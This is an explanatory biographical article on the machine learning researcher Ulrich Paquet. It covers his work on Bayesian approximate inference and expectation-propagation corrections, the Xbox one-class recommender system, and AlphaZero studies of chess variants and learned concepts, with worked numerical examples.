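# Ulrich Paquet: machine learning research and teaching, from Cambridge to Google DeepMind

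## Education in South Africa and doctoral research at Cambridge

Ulrich Paquet is a machine learning researcher who studied at the University of Pretoria and the University of Cambridge and joined DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in 2016. Before that he worked at Microsoft, mostly on the system that recommended films and games to Xbox users. He also co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, an organisation that works to strengthen machine learning in Africa, and has held posts at Stellenbosch University and at the South African centre of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences.

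Paquet's research began with optimisation. For his master's degree in computer science at Pretoria, supervised by Andries Engelbrecht, he adapted particle swarm optimisation to problems with constraints (*Training support vector machines with particle swarms*, 2004). The method keeps a set of candidate solutions, called particles, and repeatedly moves each one towards the best points that it and its neighbours have found so far. This is harder when only some points are admissible, for instance when the coordinates must add up to a fixed total. If two points satisfy such a linear equation, adding any multiple of their difference to an admissible point gives another admissible point. A swarm that starts with admissible points and moves only along such differences therefore stays admissible without further checks. Paquet's basic version could settle too early on a poor answer, so he built a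 second version to prevent this. He applied it to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of examples by the widest possible gap, because training one means minimising a quadratic function under constraints. He and Engelbrecht also published a paper on swarms and equality constraints in the journal *Fundamenta Informaticae*.

Paquet held a Commonwealth Scholarship at Cambridge, where he belonged to Wolfson College and was a doctoral student in the Computer Laboratory until April 2007, according to *Ulrich Paquet's home page*. He submitted his thesis, *Bayesian inference for latent variable models*, in March 2007, and the laboratory issued it as a technical report in July 2008 (Paquet, 2008). It examines ways to compute or approximate the quantities needed to apply Bayes' theorem. The acknowledgements do not identify anyone as his supervisor. In them, Paquet thanks Sean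 Holden, of the Computer Laboratory, for "allowing me the freedom to satisfy my curiosity", and Ole Winther, of the Technical University of Denmark, for his collaboration. He also mentions a side project with Blaise Thomson on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the recorded choices of many people.

### Bayesian inference and its intractable integrals

Bayesian inference means updating a probability distribution over unknown quantities using data. For example, suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, with a prior probability of one half for each. Three tosses all land heads. A fair coin produces this result with probability 0.125 and the biased coin with probability 0.512. Multiplying each by one half gives 0.0625 and 0.256, which add up to 0.3185. Dividing each product by this sum gives the updated distribution, called the posterior,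 which is about 0.20 for the fair coin and 0.80 for the biased one.

The sum, 0.3185, is the marginal likelihood: the probability that the model gives to the observed data, averaged over its unknowns. Physicists call the same quantity the partition function and write it Z. For data D and unknowns θ the general rule is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ.

Z is also used to compare models. A model that allows only the fair coin assigns the three heads a probability of 0.125, so the evidence for the two-coin model is about 2.5 times as strong. Following the physicist David MacKay, Paquet points out that this comparison has Ockham's razor built in. A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one, so a very flexible model, which can account for many data sets, has less probability left for any particular one.

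With two coins the sum is trivial. Paquet's main case was the mixture of Gaussians, in which each observation comes from one of K bell curves whose centres, widths and weights are unknown. Which curve produced each observation is also unknown, so Z has to cover every possible assignment, and N observations have K^N of them. For one of his data sets, the velocities of 82 galaxies, three curves give 3^82 terms, or about 1.3 × 10^39. Each term is an easy integral, but there are far too many to compute.

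Monte Carlo methods get round this by drawing random samples from the posterior. They become exact as the sample grows, but they are slow. Deterministic approximate inference swaps the posterior for a simpler distribution q that a computer can handle, and so turns an integration problem into an optimisation problem. Variational Bayes (VB) is one such method. It rests on the identity

log Z = L(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior),

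where L(q) is computable and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the posterior. KL is never negative, so L(q) is a lower bound on log Z. VB picks the member of a simple family that makes the bound as high as possible, which also brings q as close to the posterior as the family allows.

This form of KL penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and only lightly for leaving out regions that matter, so q tends to be too narrow and therefore overconfident. Hjort and Titterington (2010) worked out the extent of this overconfidence for a mixture with one unknown mean in *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems*. With plenty of data, VB gives the same precision as if the component behind each observation were known.

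Expectation propagation (EP), which the computer scientist Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, does better on this count. The posterior is proportional to a product of factors, one for the prior and one for each observation. EP gives every awkward factor a simple stand-in, usually Gaussian in shape, and refines the stand-ins one at a time:

1. Remove one stand-in from the current approximation q.
2. Put the true factor in its place.
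3. Choose a new q with the same averages, such as mean and variance, as the resulting hybrid.
4. Work out what stand-in would have produced this new q, then go on to another factor, and repeat until nothing changes.

EP handles only one difficult factor at a time, so for a mixture each step involves about K terms rather than K^N. Hjort and Titterington found that EP-style updates gave the correct large-sample variance in several one-parameter mixtures, though one of their examples was an exception. However, EP gives no bound on Z and may fail to converge.

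### What the thesis found

The thesis has six chapters. Chapters 2 and 3 treat VB and EP as two settings of a single algorithm by Minka, with an adjustable number α that is 0 for VB and 1 for EP. Paquet derived the algorithm for mixtures of Gaussians, including the EP version, which was new. In chapter 4 he builds the benchmark using parallel tempering, in which several samplers run on flattened versions of the posterior and exchange states, so that a sampler stuck on one peak can reach another. Each version raises the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1, and integrating the average log likelihood over β gives log Z.

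That integral is hard to estimate near β = 0, where the average log likelihood changes sharply. On the galaxy data it rose from about −172,000 at β = 0 to −1,710 at β = 0.001. Paquet proposed a curve for interpolating between these values, and also a variant that starts from a narrower distribution than the prior.

Against this benchmark, Paquet judged VB, EP and the halfway setting α = ½ all suitable for choosing between models and predicting new observations. EP generally came closer than VB to the true log marginal likelihood and made slightly better predictions. He also settled two questions that Minka had left open, by showing that EP can converge to different solutions and that the solution can depend on the starting point and the order in which EP processes the data. With three components on the galaxy data, one solution gave a log Z of −243.8 and another gave −232.4, a difference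 of a factor of roughly 90,000 in Z. A single run of EP is therefore a weak basis for choosing a model.

In Chapter 5, Paquet used variational ideas to design the moves of a Monte Carlo sampler, then proved on a toy example that the sampler can get stuck far out in the tails, where it rejects almost every move. He concluded that the method was impractical on its own.

### Correcting expectation propagation

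A user of EP still can't tell how wrong a given answer is without running the slow benchmark. At the end of chapter 3, Paquet sketched another way to find out, crediting the idea to a 2006 paper by the physicist Manfred Opper. Opper, Paquet and Winther developed it fully in *Improving on Expectation Propagation* (2008), where they derived an exact expression for what EP leaves out.

Write f_n for the true factors and g_n for their stand-ins. The posterior is the product of the f_n divided by Z, and the approximation q is the product of the g_n. The hybrid from step 2 above, with one true factor put back, is the tilted distribution

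q_n = (1/Z_n) · q · f_n / g_n,

where Z_n makes its total probability one. EP's estimate of the marginal likelihood, Z_EP, is the product of all the Z_n. Now solve the definition for the true factor, which gives f_n = Z_n · g_n · q_n / q, and multiply over all n. The Z_n combine into Z_EP and the g_n into q, so

product of all f_n = Z_EP · q · (product of all q_n / q).

Integrating both sides gives Z = Z_EP × R, where R is the average, under q, of the product of the ratios q_n / q. No approximation has entered so far, and R is as hard to compute as Z was. But if EP has worked well, each q_n is close to q and the differences e_n = q_n / q − 1 are small. Multiplying out the product of the terms (1 + e_n) gives

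R = 1 + (sum of the averages of e_n) + (sum over pairs of the averages of e_m e_n) + …

The first sum is zero because the average of e_n under q is the total probability of q_n minus that of q, and both are one. EP is therefore correct to first order, and the leading error comes from pairs of factors.

The following example shows the arithmetic with two factors, invented numbers, and a θ that takes four values. The three distributions below have different shapes, but all have mean 0 and variance 5, as EP's matching requires.

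| θ | q | q_1 | q_2 | e_1 | e_2 | e_1 × e_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.004 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.22 | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The columns e_1 and e_2 each average to zero. Their product averages 0.02, and two factors form only one pair, so R = 1.02 exactly. If EP's estimate of Z were 0.050, the true value would be 0.051. With more factors, the series also includes triples and larger groups, and the practical method is to stop after the pairs. 155 observations give 11,935 pairs, which is manageable.

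### Tests of the correction

Opper and colleagues tried the pair correction on measurements of acid-neutralising capacity from 155 lakes in Wisconsin. They wanted to find how many bell curves, or components, best describe the lakes, as measured by the marginal likelihood. EP's estimates peaked at the wrong number. In the thesis, EP had favoured two components for these data. The correction at three components was large enough to change the choice without any Monte Carlo run. It also indicated that EP's original estimate was doubtful.

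For models with many Gaussian unknowns, they used a different expansion, in cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the higher ones capture features such as lopsidedness, which a Gaussian lacks. EP matches the first two, so its error comes from the third and higher cumulants. The leading correction is small when the unknowns are only weakly correlated. They compared this correction with careful Monte Carlo estimates of the true error on a task of distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s, with 767 images, and it took less computation than EP itself.

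The hardest test used Ising models, networks of variables that are each +1 or −1 and push their neighbours towards the same or the opposite value. With 16 variables, a computer can find the exact answer by listing every state. Each figure below is the largest error in any single variable's probabilities, averaged over 100 random networks. Six of the twelve settings are shown.

| Network | Coupling and strength | EP error | Error after correction |
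|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | repulsive, 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| Fully connected | mixed, 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Fully connected | attractive, 0.12 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| 4 × 4 grid | mixed, 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 4 × 4 grid | repulsive, 2.0 | 0.198 | 0.424 |
| 4 × 4 grid | attractive, 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.473 |

The correction improved on EP in all six fully connected settings, by about fivefold at best, and made the results worse in all six grid settings, including one where EP's error was only 0.011. These results do not fully match the conclusion of Opper and colleagues that the correction improves results by an order of magnitude where EP already works well and may worsen them where it does not.

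It would therefore be a mistake to apply the correction automatically and trust the result. The size of the correction is more useful, because a user can see it without knowing the true answer. In the easy repulsive case, the correction can have changed the probabilities by at most about 0.004. In the hardest grid case, it must have changed them by about 0.3 on average, which is reason to discard both the original and the corrected probabilities. A better approximation is then needed. On the same grid, a version of EP that keeps some of the links between variables reduced the error to 0.0002.

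A small correction is weaker evidence, because the answer can still be bad. In the fully connected attractive case, EP was off by 0.117 and the correction removed only 0.01 of that error. The terms left out of the series may also be large, and nobody has a general rule for how small the correction must be.

### The journal papers and EP today

*Perturbation Corrections in Approximate Inference* (Paquet, Winther and Opper, 2009), the first journal paper, dealt with mixtures at length and added a correction to the posterior itself. The corrected posterior is the sum of the tilted distributions minus N − 1 copies of q, where N is the number of factors. It takes almost no extra computation, because EP has already computed these distributions. In the four-value example, the corrected probabilities are 0.215, 0.355, 0.145 and 0.285. The exact ones are 0.212, 0.357, 0.151 and 0.280, while EP on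 its own gives 0.25 for each value. Unlike a real probability, the corrected version can be negative in places, though predictions averaged over it usually stay positive.

They also ran EP on 3,600 random data sets drawn from mixtures of three components. The corrections stayed near zero as the data sets grew if the components were well separated. When the components overlapped, the corrections were large for small data sets and EP often failed to converge. With eight observations, it failed on all 30 sets.

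Paquet and colleagues also point out that the pair correction covers only the area around one peak of the posterior. Swapping the labels of K components doesn't change the data, so the true posterior can have K! equivalent peaks (six for three components), and EP usually approximates just one of them. When there is plenty of data, they suggest multiplying the marginal likelihood by K!, an adjustment that is typically much larger than the pair correction. Predictions are barely affected because every peak gives the same ones.

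Paquet was at Microsoft Research in Cambridge by the time of the second journal paper, *Perturbative Corrections for Approximate Inference in Gaussian Latent Variable Models* (Opper, Paquet and Winther, 2013), which systematically developed the cumulant expansion for the marginal likelihood and other averages of interest. The three later extended the idea to variational methods with two more co-authors. *Perturbation Theory for Variational Inference* (Opper, Fraccaro and colleagues) treats the variational Bayes bound as the first term of a series and derives the terms that follow.

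EP is still used, mostly by specialists working with statistical models. *Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression models* (2025) applies it to regression with ordered categories, such as survey answers from poor to excellent. *Expectation-Propagation for Bayesian Empirical Likelihood Inference* (2025) extends it to cases where the analyst does not specify a full probability model for the data, and contains a proof that EP's answer and the exact posterior become equivalent as the data grow. Paquet's corrections, by contrast, concern EP's error on the data set at hand.

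The main obstacle is still having to match averages by hand. *Likelihood-free Posterior Density Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Inference Problems* (2025) describes EP as often easier to implement than Monte Carlo sampling, but only where the likelihood has a workable formula and someone has derived the updates. Even logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, needs averages that have no convenient formula, and *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (2026) cites EP as a reason to keep looking for one.

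## Recommending films and games at Microsoft

Between his doctorate and DeepMind, Paquet worked at two Cambridge start-ups, with a longer period at Microsoft in between. His home page lists Imense in 2008–9, Microsoft's FUSE Labs in 2010–11, four years on the Xbox recommendations team, and VocalIQ, which Apple bought, in 2015–16.

Imense made software that searched photographs by their content, without captions. According to The Engineer's *Picking out pictures*, the company could not afford to test the software on millions of images until particle physicists lent it their computing grid, which it used to analyse three million. Paquet worked mainly on face recognition and similar-image search. A face recognition program first has to locate features such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. In *Convexity and Bayesian Constrained Local Models*, Paquet (2009) showed that an existing way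 of doing this was one solution of a Bayesian inference problem. The Bayesian version can also use information from the initial face detection, and it located features more accurately on two public collections of face photographs.

FUSE Labs had a group at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. In May 2010 it launched Project Emporia, which recommended Twitter posts and adjusted to each user's feedback. In a launch note on Microsoft's site, someone signing as Don thanked an "Ulrich" on the team, who was very probably Paquet.

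The Xbox work had begun by December 2011, when Graepel described a recommender for Xbox Live in *Collaborative Learning of Preferences for Recommending Games and Media* (2012). Xbox Live then had more than 35 million users. Paquet's main collaborator was Noam Koenigstein, of Microsoft's research and development centre in Herzliya, Israel. Paquet worked there and in Britain, according to MyBroadband's *The South African AI researcher who has worked for Microsoft, Apple* (2025).

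### Data without dislikes

Collaborative filtering is easiest when people rate things, because a one-star rating is a clear dislike. But Xbox mostly had records of what people had watched, played or bought. *The Xbox recommender system* (Koenigstein, Nice and colleagues, 2012), which Paquet co-wrote, describes a system for films and games that relied largely on this implicit feedback.

These are one-class data, which record what people chose but never what they rejected. Someone who has not watched a film may dislike it or may never have considered it. A program cannot ignore the unwatched films, because the remaining data would fit the conclusion that everyone likes everything. Treating every unwatched film as a dislike is also wrong, since nobody considers more than a small part of the catalogue.

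Paquet and Koenigstein (2013), in *One-class Collaborative Filtering with Random Graphs*, split each viewing into two steps:

p(watched) = p(considered) × p(liked if considered).

In the model, people watch every film they consider and like, and no others. The figures below are invented, and cover one user and two films.

| Probability | Popular film | Obscure film |
|---|---|---|
| Considered | 0.40 | 0.02 |
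| Liked if considered | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Considered and liked, so watched | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Considered but not liked | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Never considered | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The user is almost seven times as likely to watch the popular film, but would be three times as likely to enjoy the obscure one if they knew about it. A recommender that ranks films by taste, rather than by the chance of a viewing, will therefore put the obscure film first.

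Not watching a popular film is much stronger evidence of dislike than not watching an obscure one. In the table, if the user has not watched the popular film, the chance that they considered and rejected it is 0.30 / 0.90, or one in three. For the obscure film, it is 0.005 / 0.985, or about one in 200.

The "liked" probability comes from matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, 20 each in the published tests. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, then adds up the products and a bias for the film's general appeal. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), turns the total a into a probability. For example, if each list had only two numbers, the user might have (1.0, −0.5) and the obscure film (1.0, −0.4), with a bias of −0.1. The total would be 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, which gives the 0.75 in the table. The program finds values that fit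 the viewings, without anyone deciding in advance what the numbers stand for.

### Fitting the model

Paquet and Koenigstein treat the data as a graph, with a line from each user to each film they watched. They assume this graph is part of a larger, hidden one that joins each user to every film they considered. The lines found only in the hidden graph are the unrecorded rejections.

Xbox had around a trillion pairs of users and films, too many to estimate separately whether each user had considered each film. Instead, the program repeatedly draws a random version of the hidden graph. For a user who has watched seven films, it keeps those seven and draws seven others to treat as rejected, choosing popular films more often. In the simplest version, a film's chance of being drawn is proportional to its number of viewings. An adjustable setting can make popular films a smaller share of the rejections,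 in case they are popular because they are better.

The even split between viewings and rejections is an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. It fixes the average "liked" probability at about one half, so the probabilities are better for comparing films than for estimating how many films people dislike.

Sampling greatly reduces the work. The Xbox test data covered 6.2 million users, about 12,000 films and 44 million viewings. A sampled graph contains the 44 million viewings and an equal number of supposed rejections. That makes 88 million pairs, about 850 times fewer than the roughly 74 billion possible pairs of a user and a film.

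To fit the model, Paquet and Koenigstein used variational Bayes, with a separate Gaussian for each of a user's or film's numbers. Its lower bound on the log marginal likelihood has a term for every possible pair, weighted by the probability that the user considered the film. For any quantity f that depends on the film, however,

sum over all films of p(considered) × f = average over random graphs of (sum of f over the films joined to the user).

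For the average Xbox user, who had watched about seven films, the left side has 12,000 terms, while the sum for any one graph on the right has about 14. The program can therefore work with one random graph at a time:

1. Draw a new hidden graph.
2. Work out the best Gaussians for every user as if this graph were correct.
3. Move each user's current values part of the way towards the new ones.
4. Do the same for the films, then start again with another graph.

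In step 3, a current value of 10 moves to 11 if the new graph gives 14 and the step size is 0.25. The program takes full steps for roughly the first ten rounds to avoid settling early on a poor solution. After that the steps shrink, and the random differences between graphs average out.

The logistic function does not combine neatly with Gaussians, so Paquet and Koenigstein replaced it with a simpler lower bound that gives each update an explicit formula.

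The computation also divides easily among processors. Lines in the graph only join users to films, so while the films' values stay fixed, no user's update depends on any other user's. The program can therefore update all the users at once, and then all the films. If the data is too large for one machine, several machines can each hold a block of films and send the others a short summary of what that block implies about each user.

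The method keeps a distribution for each number, so its predictions also account for uncertainty about a new user. Greater uncertainty moves predictions closer to one half. If the total a has a mean of 1.1 and no uncertainty, the "liked" probability is 0.75. With the same mean and a variance of 4, it falls to about 0.67.

### The tests and the choice of metric

Paquet and Koenigstein tested the model on the Xbox sample and on ratings from the Netflix Prize, a public competition to improve film recommendations. They counted four- and five-star Netflix ratings as viewings and ignored the rest. They removed one film at random from each user's record, trained the model on what remained, and checked its predictions for the missing film.

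In the first test, the model predicted whether a user would like the missing film, given that they had considered it. The error settled at 16 to 19% once users had watched between ten and twenty films. For users who had watched one film, most predictions were close to 50%.

Paquet and Koenigstein consider this error in line with that of rating-based systems, which are typically off by about 20% of the rating scale. But the two figures measure different things. All the missing films were ones the user had watched, so the right answer was always "liked", and a program that always predicted "liked" would have made no errors. The result shows that the model recognises films people chose, but not that it can detect dislikes. The one- and two-star Netflix ratings could have provided real dislikes to test this.

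The second test compared the model with Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a leading method at the time. BPR learns to rank the films a user has watched above those they have not. For each user, every method ranked the missing film among all the unwatched ones. The score is the share of unwatched films ranked below the missing film, so a missing film ranked above 940 of 1,000 unwatched films scores 0.94. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

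BPR had the best average score across users. The new model also did well when it multiplied the "liked" probability by popularity. Both methods did poorly on less popular films, where the "liked" probability alone did best, just ahead of a version of BPR trained to pick out a user's films from other popular ones. The pattern was the same on both data sets.

The two averages favour different methods because they weight films differently. Popular films have more viewings, so they are more often the missing film, and an average over users mostly reflects how well a method ranks popular films. Suppose 100 users each have one missing film, and 90 of these films are popular and 10 are obscure. Method A scores 0.98 on the popular films and 0.50 on the obscure ones, while method B scores 0.85 and 0.80. Averaged over the 100 users, A wins by 0.932 to 0.845. If popular and obscure films count equally,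 B wins by 0.825 to 0.740.

BPR also had an advantage because, as Paquet and Koenigstein point out, its standard version directly optimises the average rank. They argue that a good recommender should suggest less obvious films that the user will like. That is a reasonable aim, since people tend to find popular films without help, but it is a judgement about what recommendations are for. Their model keeps popularity and taste separate, so the operator of a service can make that judgement by choosing how much weight to give each, and can test the choice on live users. Neither average measures whether a recommendation led anyone to watch something they would otherwise have missed.

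### The system in use

According to Paquet and Koenigstein, the 2013 model was a core part of Xbox Live, where it replaced the 2012 version and served recommendations to more than 50 million users worldwide. They thank three colleagues for management and engineering. AIMS South Africa's *Prof. Ulrich Paquet* credits Paquet with co-developing the core of the recommender, which is fair because the work always had several authors.

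*Xbox movies recommendations*, a second paper from 2013, deals with films that few people had watched. Its model also uses the labels attached to films in the catalogue and learns which of them help to predict viewings. The model predicted more accurately than the methods it was compared with, especially for less popular films.

Scoring a whole catalogue also takes too long when a user is waiting. *Speeding Up the Xbox Recommender System Using a Euclidean Transformation*, by Bachrach, Finkelstein, Paquet and four others, turned the search for the highest-scoring items into a search for the nearest points in space, for which fast methods exist. The approximate search was much faster but made the recommendations slightly worse.

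The sampling also had drawbacks. It doubled the amount of data, and the constantly changing rejections made it awkward to spread the work over many machines. *Scalable Bayesian Modelling of Paired Symbols* (Paquet, Koenigstein and Winther, 2014) replaced the random draws with a summary of all the possible rejections, which the program computes once before it updates the users and once before it updates the films. On one 24-core machine, a full round of updates for the Xbox sample took about two and a half minutes. The new method beat BPR on average rank on the Xbox data, but BPR was slightly ahead on Netflix.

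Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. In a 2024 interview quoted by MyBroadband, Paquet said that his team did all the machine learning design for the console's recommender, which took two or three years to get right. On his home page he calls the launch a highlight, and in the interview he recalled that he "got goosebumps when everyone started turning on their consoles".

The last of the Xbox papers, *Beyond Collaborative Filtering*, starts from a limitation of the earlier work, which is that predicting taste well is not enough to predict clicks. Sar Shalom, Koenigstein and colleagues (2016), with Paquet as third author, studied how people responded to whole lists of recommendations. The Xbox 360 home screen showed two recommendations, one above the other. Clicks on the upper item depended mainly on how well it matched the user's taste, while clicks on the lower item also depended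 on the one above it. When the system predicted with high confidence that the user would like the lower item, two similar items drew more clicks, but when confidence was low, a more varied pair worked better.

They therefore added a second program that combined the 2013 model's predictions with other information, such as the time of day and how often the user had already seen an item. They estimated that it would triple the click rate on the home screen and multiply it by 2.7 on a separate page of recommendations. When they weighted each user equally, these estimates fell to factors of 1.8 and 1.4.

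These estimates come from past records, without a live trial. If the existing system showed a list on 10% of visits and the new system would show it on 30%, each recorded click on that list counts three times. The method works only for lists that the existing system had shown, so the new system could choose only among those.

Many large services have since moved from matrix factorisation to neural networks that treat a person's history as a sequence and predict the next item. One-class data remains a problem, and developers still often train these networks on sampled negatives.

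### VocalIQ and Apple

Paquet left Microsoft in 2015 for VocalIQ, a University of Cambridge spin-out that made software for spoken conversation with computers. Apple confirmed in October that it had bought the company (Vanian, 2015, *Why Apple just bought an artificial intelligence startup*). Paquet became a research manager at Apple, according to MyBroadband.

Paquet listed Apple as his affiliation on the 2015 workshop paper that extended his corrections to variational methods. Its example is a small recommender in which one number describes a user, another describes an item, and their product predicts the rating. Opper and colleagues show that when the rating is noisy enough, variational Bayes sets the averages of both numbers to zero and predicts a rating of zero, even though the user gave a 2. The first correction brings the prediction close to the exact answer, but adding the second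 makes it worse. They expected the corrections to matter most for users and items with few ratings. Paquet joined DeepMind in 2016.

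## Studying chess with AlphaZero at DeepMind

Paquet joined DeepMind as a senior research scientist, according to MyBroadband. An undated speaker profile, Norway Summit's *AlphaZero, chess, and self-learning systems*, gives his title as senior staff research scientist, and he still listed Google DeepMind as his affiliation on a March 2025 paper. His chess papers there are about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that was given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go and learned to play them by playing against itself.

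MyBroadband counts AlphaZero among the projects Paquet worked on, but he did not co-write the papers that introduced it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) first described the system. Its 13 authors include Thore Graepel, who had earlier described the Xbox Live recommender, but not Paquet. The 2018 version in *Science* has the same 13 authors, according to the reference list of *ChessQA* (2025). DeepMind's announcement that year, *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), has four authors, and Paquet is not one of them.

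Paquet's published work on AlphaZero starts from the finished system. He and his colleagues retrained it under new rules and examined what its network had learned. Norway Summit describes his work on AlphaZero in the same way. Author lists can leave out people who helped, so this doesn't rule out that he also helped build the system.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search explores possible continuations, trying a move more often if the network gives it a high probability or if it has led to good positions. AlphaZero plays the move that the search tried most.

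The search usually improves on the network's first estimate, so the network is trained to match the search. For example, the network might give three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a search of 800 simulations might then try them 200, 560 and 40 times. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards 25%, 70% and 5%, and shifts its forecast towards the actual result of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games for training. The process begins with random play and uses no human games.

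In 2017 AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

### Changing the rules of chess

Top-level chess produces many draws, and players memorise long openings prepared with computers. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, had publicly argued for abolishing castling, the move that takes the king to safety beside a rook. Many players would normally need years to find out how a new rule affects expert play. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) instead had AlphaZero learn nine variants of chess. Nenad Tomašev and Paquet are joint first authors, and Kramnik is a co-author.

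For each variant and for ordinary chess, they trained a separate network from scratch for a million steps. Each network then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. AlphaZero would otherwise repeat almost the same game, so it chose the first ten moves on each side partly at random, favouring the moves its search had tried most. White's score in the table counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

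| Variant | Rule change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Knight's value in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 51.8% | 50.8% | 3.05 |
| No-castling | No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 2.97 |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 3.14 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% | 2.95 |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 53.0% | 51.1% | 2.95 |
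| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% | 2.25 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the rank after their starting one | 53.6% | 50.9% | 2.72 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can move back one square | 51.1% | 50.1% | 2.65 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can move sideways one square | 52.8% | 50.5% | 1.80 |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 3.10 |

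The piece values come from a simple formula that predicts the result of a game from only the difference in piece counts. For ordinary chess, it gave values close to the textbook ones, including 5.63 pawns for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. In variants where pawns are more mobile, each pawn is worth more, so a knight is worth fewer pawns.

Tomašev and colleagues compared the variants' draw rates using Bayesian inference. They treated every combination of win, draw and loss rates as equally likely at first, then used the games to compute a posterior distribution for each variant. To estimate the probability that one variant had a lower draw rate than another, they repeatedly sampled a rate from each posterior and counted how often the first was lower. For example, if one variant drew 850 of 1,000 games and another drew 870 of 1,000, the probability that the first had the lower underlying rate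 would be about 90%. With the same percentages over 10,000 games each, it would be above 99.9%.

Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win all produced fewer draws than ordinary chess at both speeds. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a shorter account published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2022, puts the probability that each variant has a lower draw rate at 99.9% or more for the fast games and 87% or more for the slow ones. These probabilities don't measure the size of the difference, which may be small. Stalemate=win led to 2.4% fewer draws at one second per move and only 0.8% fewer at one minute. Kramnik also thought this rule changed little, because the weaker side can almost always defend without relying on stalemate.

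Pawn one square and Pawn-back had the most draws. Every variant produced more draws with more thinking time, which suggests that all of them may be draws with perfect play, as many people believe ordinary chess is.

A rule that reduces draws might also leave players with too few sensible openings. To check this, Tomašev and colleagues used the network's move probabilities to estimate the number of plausible ways for both sides to play their first ten moves. They found about 2.6 trillion for ordinary chess, 1.3 trillion for Torpedo and 1.0 trillion for No-castling. They concluded that more decisive variants tend to have fewer openings, although Semi-torpedo and Stalemate=win are more decisive than ordinary chess and have more openings.

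Kramnik judged the games for their appeal. He liked No-castling because both kings often stay exposed, and Torpedo for its attacking chances. He found some of the patterns in Pawn-sideways "alien".

All the statistics come from AlphaZero playing itself. No other strong players of these variants existed to test it against, so Tomašev and colleagues assumed the networks were about equally strong. They also assumed that positions AlphaZero finds hard to calculate are hard for people, and called the results a preliminary guess about human play. In the first No-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner. That agrees with the prediction, but one tournament is not enough to separate the effect of the rule from that of its unfamiliarity. By 2022 people could play four of the variants on Chess.com.

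### Looking for human concepts in the network

Researchers had already found human concepts in networks that learned from data made by people. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its network might have had nothing in common with how people think about chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including Paquet, Kramnik and Been Kim (then at Google Brain), looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They argued that if strong networks share no concepts with people, that limits how well people can understand faithful explanations of the networks' decisions.

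The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), explains the test. A position passes through 20 blocks of the network, and each block turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To test for material, for instance, they took Stockfish's material score for 100,000 positions from human games, found the weights that best reproduced it, and then checked the probe on 30,000 new positions. If the probe predicts the score well, material can be read from that block's activations.

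They repeated this for every block and at many stages of training, using parts of Stockfish's evaluation and 116 concepts of their own. The probe is too simple to compute much itself, so a good result means that the network already represents the information in an accessible form. As a check, they also ran the probes on the raw input and on an untrained network.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. In the trained network, accuracy rose through roughly the first ten blocks and then levelled off. The relative importance of material was mostly settled between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and standard openings appeared between about 25,000 and 60,000. Kramnik compared games between successive versions before he saw these results. He described the version at 16,000 steps as having a crude grasp of material and the version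 at 32,000 as having a solid grasp. The later version won all 100 games between them. He thought the main improvement after that was in judging attacks and king safety.

AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training, while recorded human play became more varied over time. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, whereas the earliest recorded human games overwhelmingly opened with the king's pawn moving two squares. Separate training runs also differed in the moves they favoured. In one much-studied position, two runs gave the Berlin Defence, a solid reply for Black, probabilities of 93% and 89%, and two others gave it 5.5% and 7.7%.

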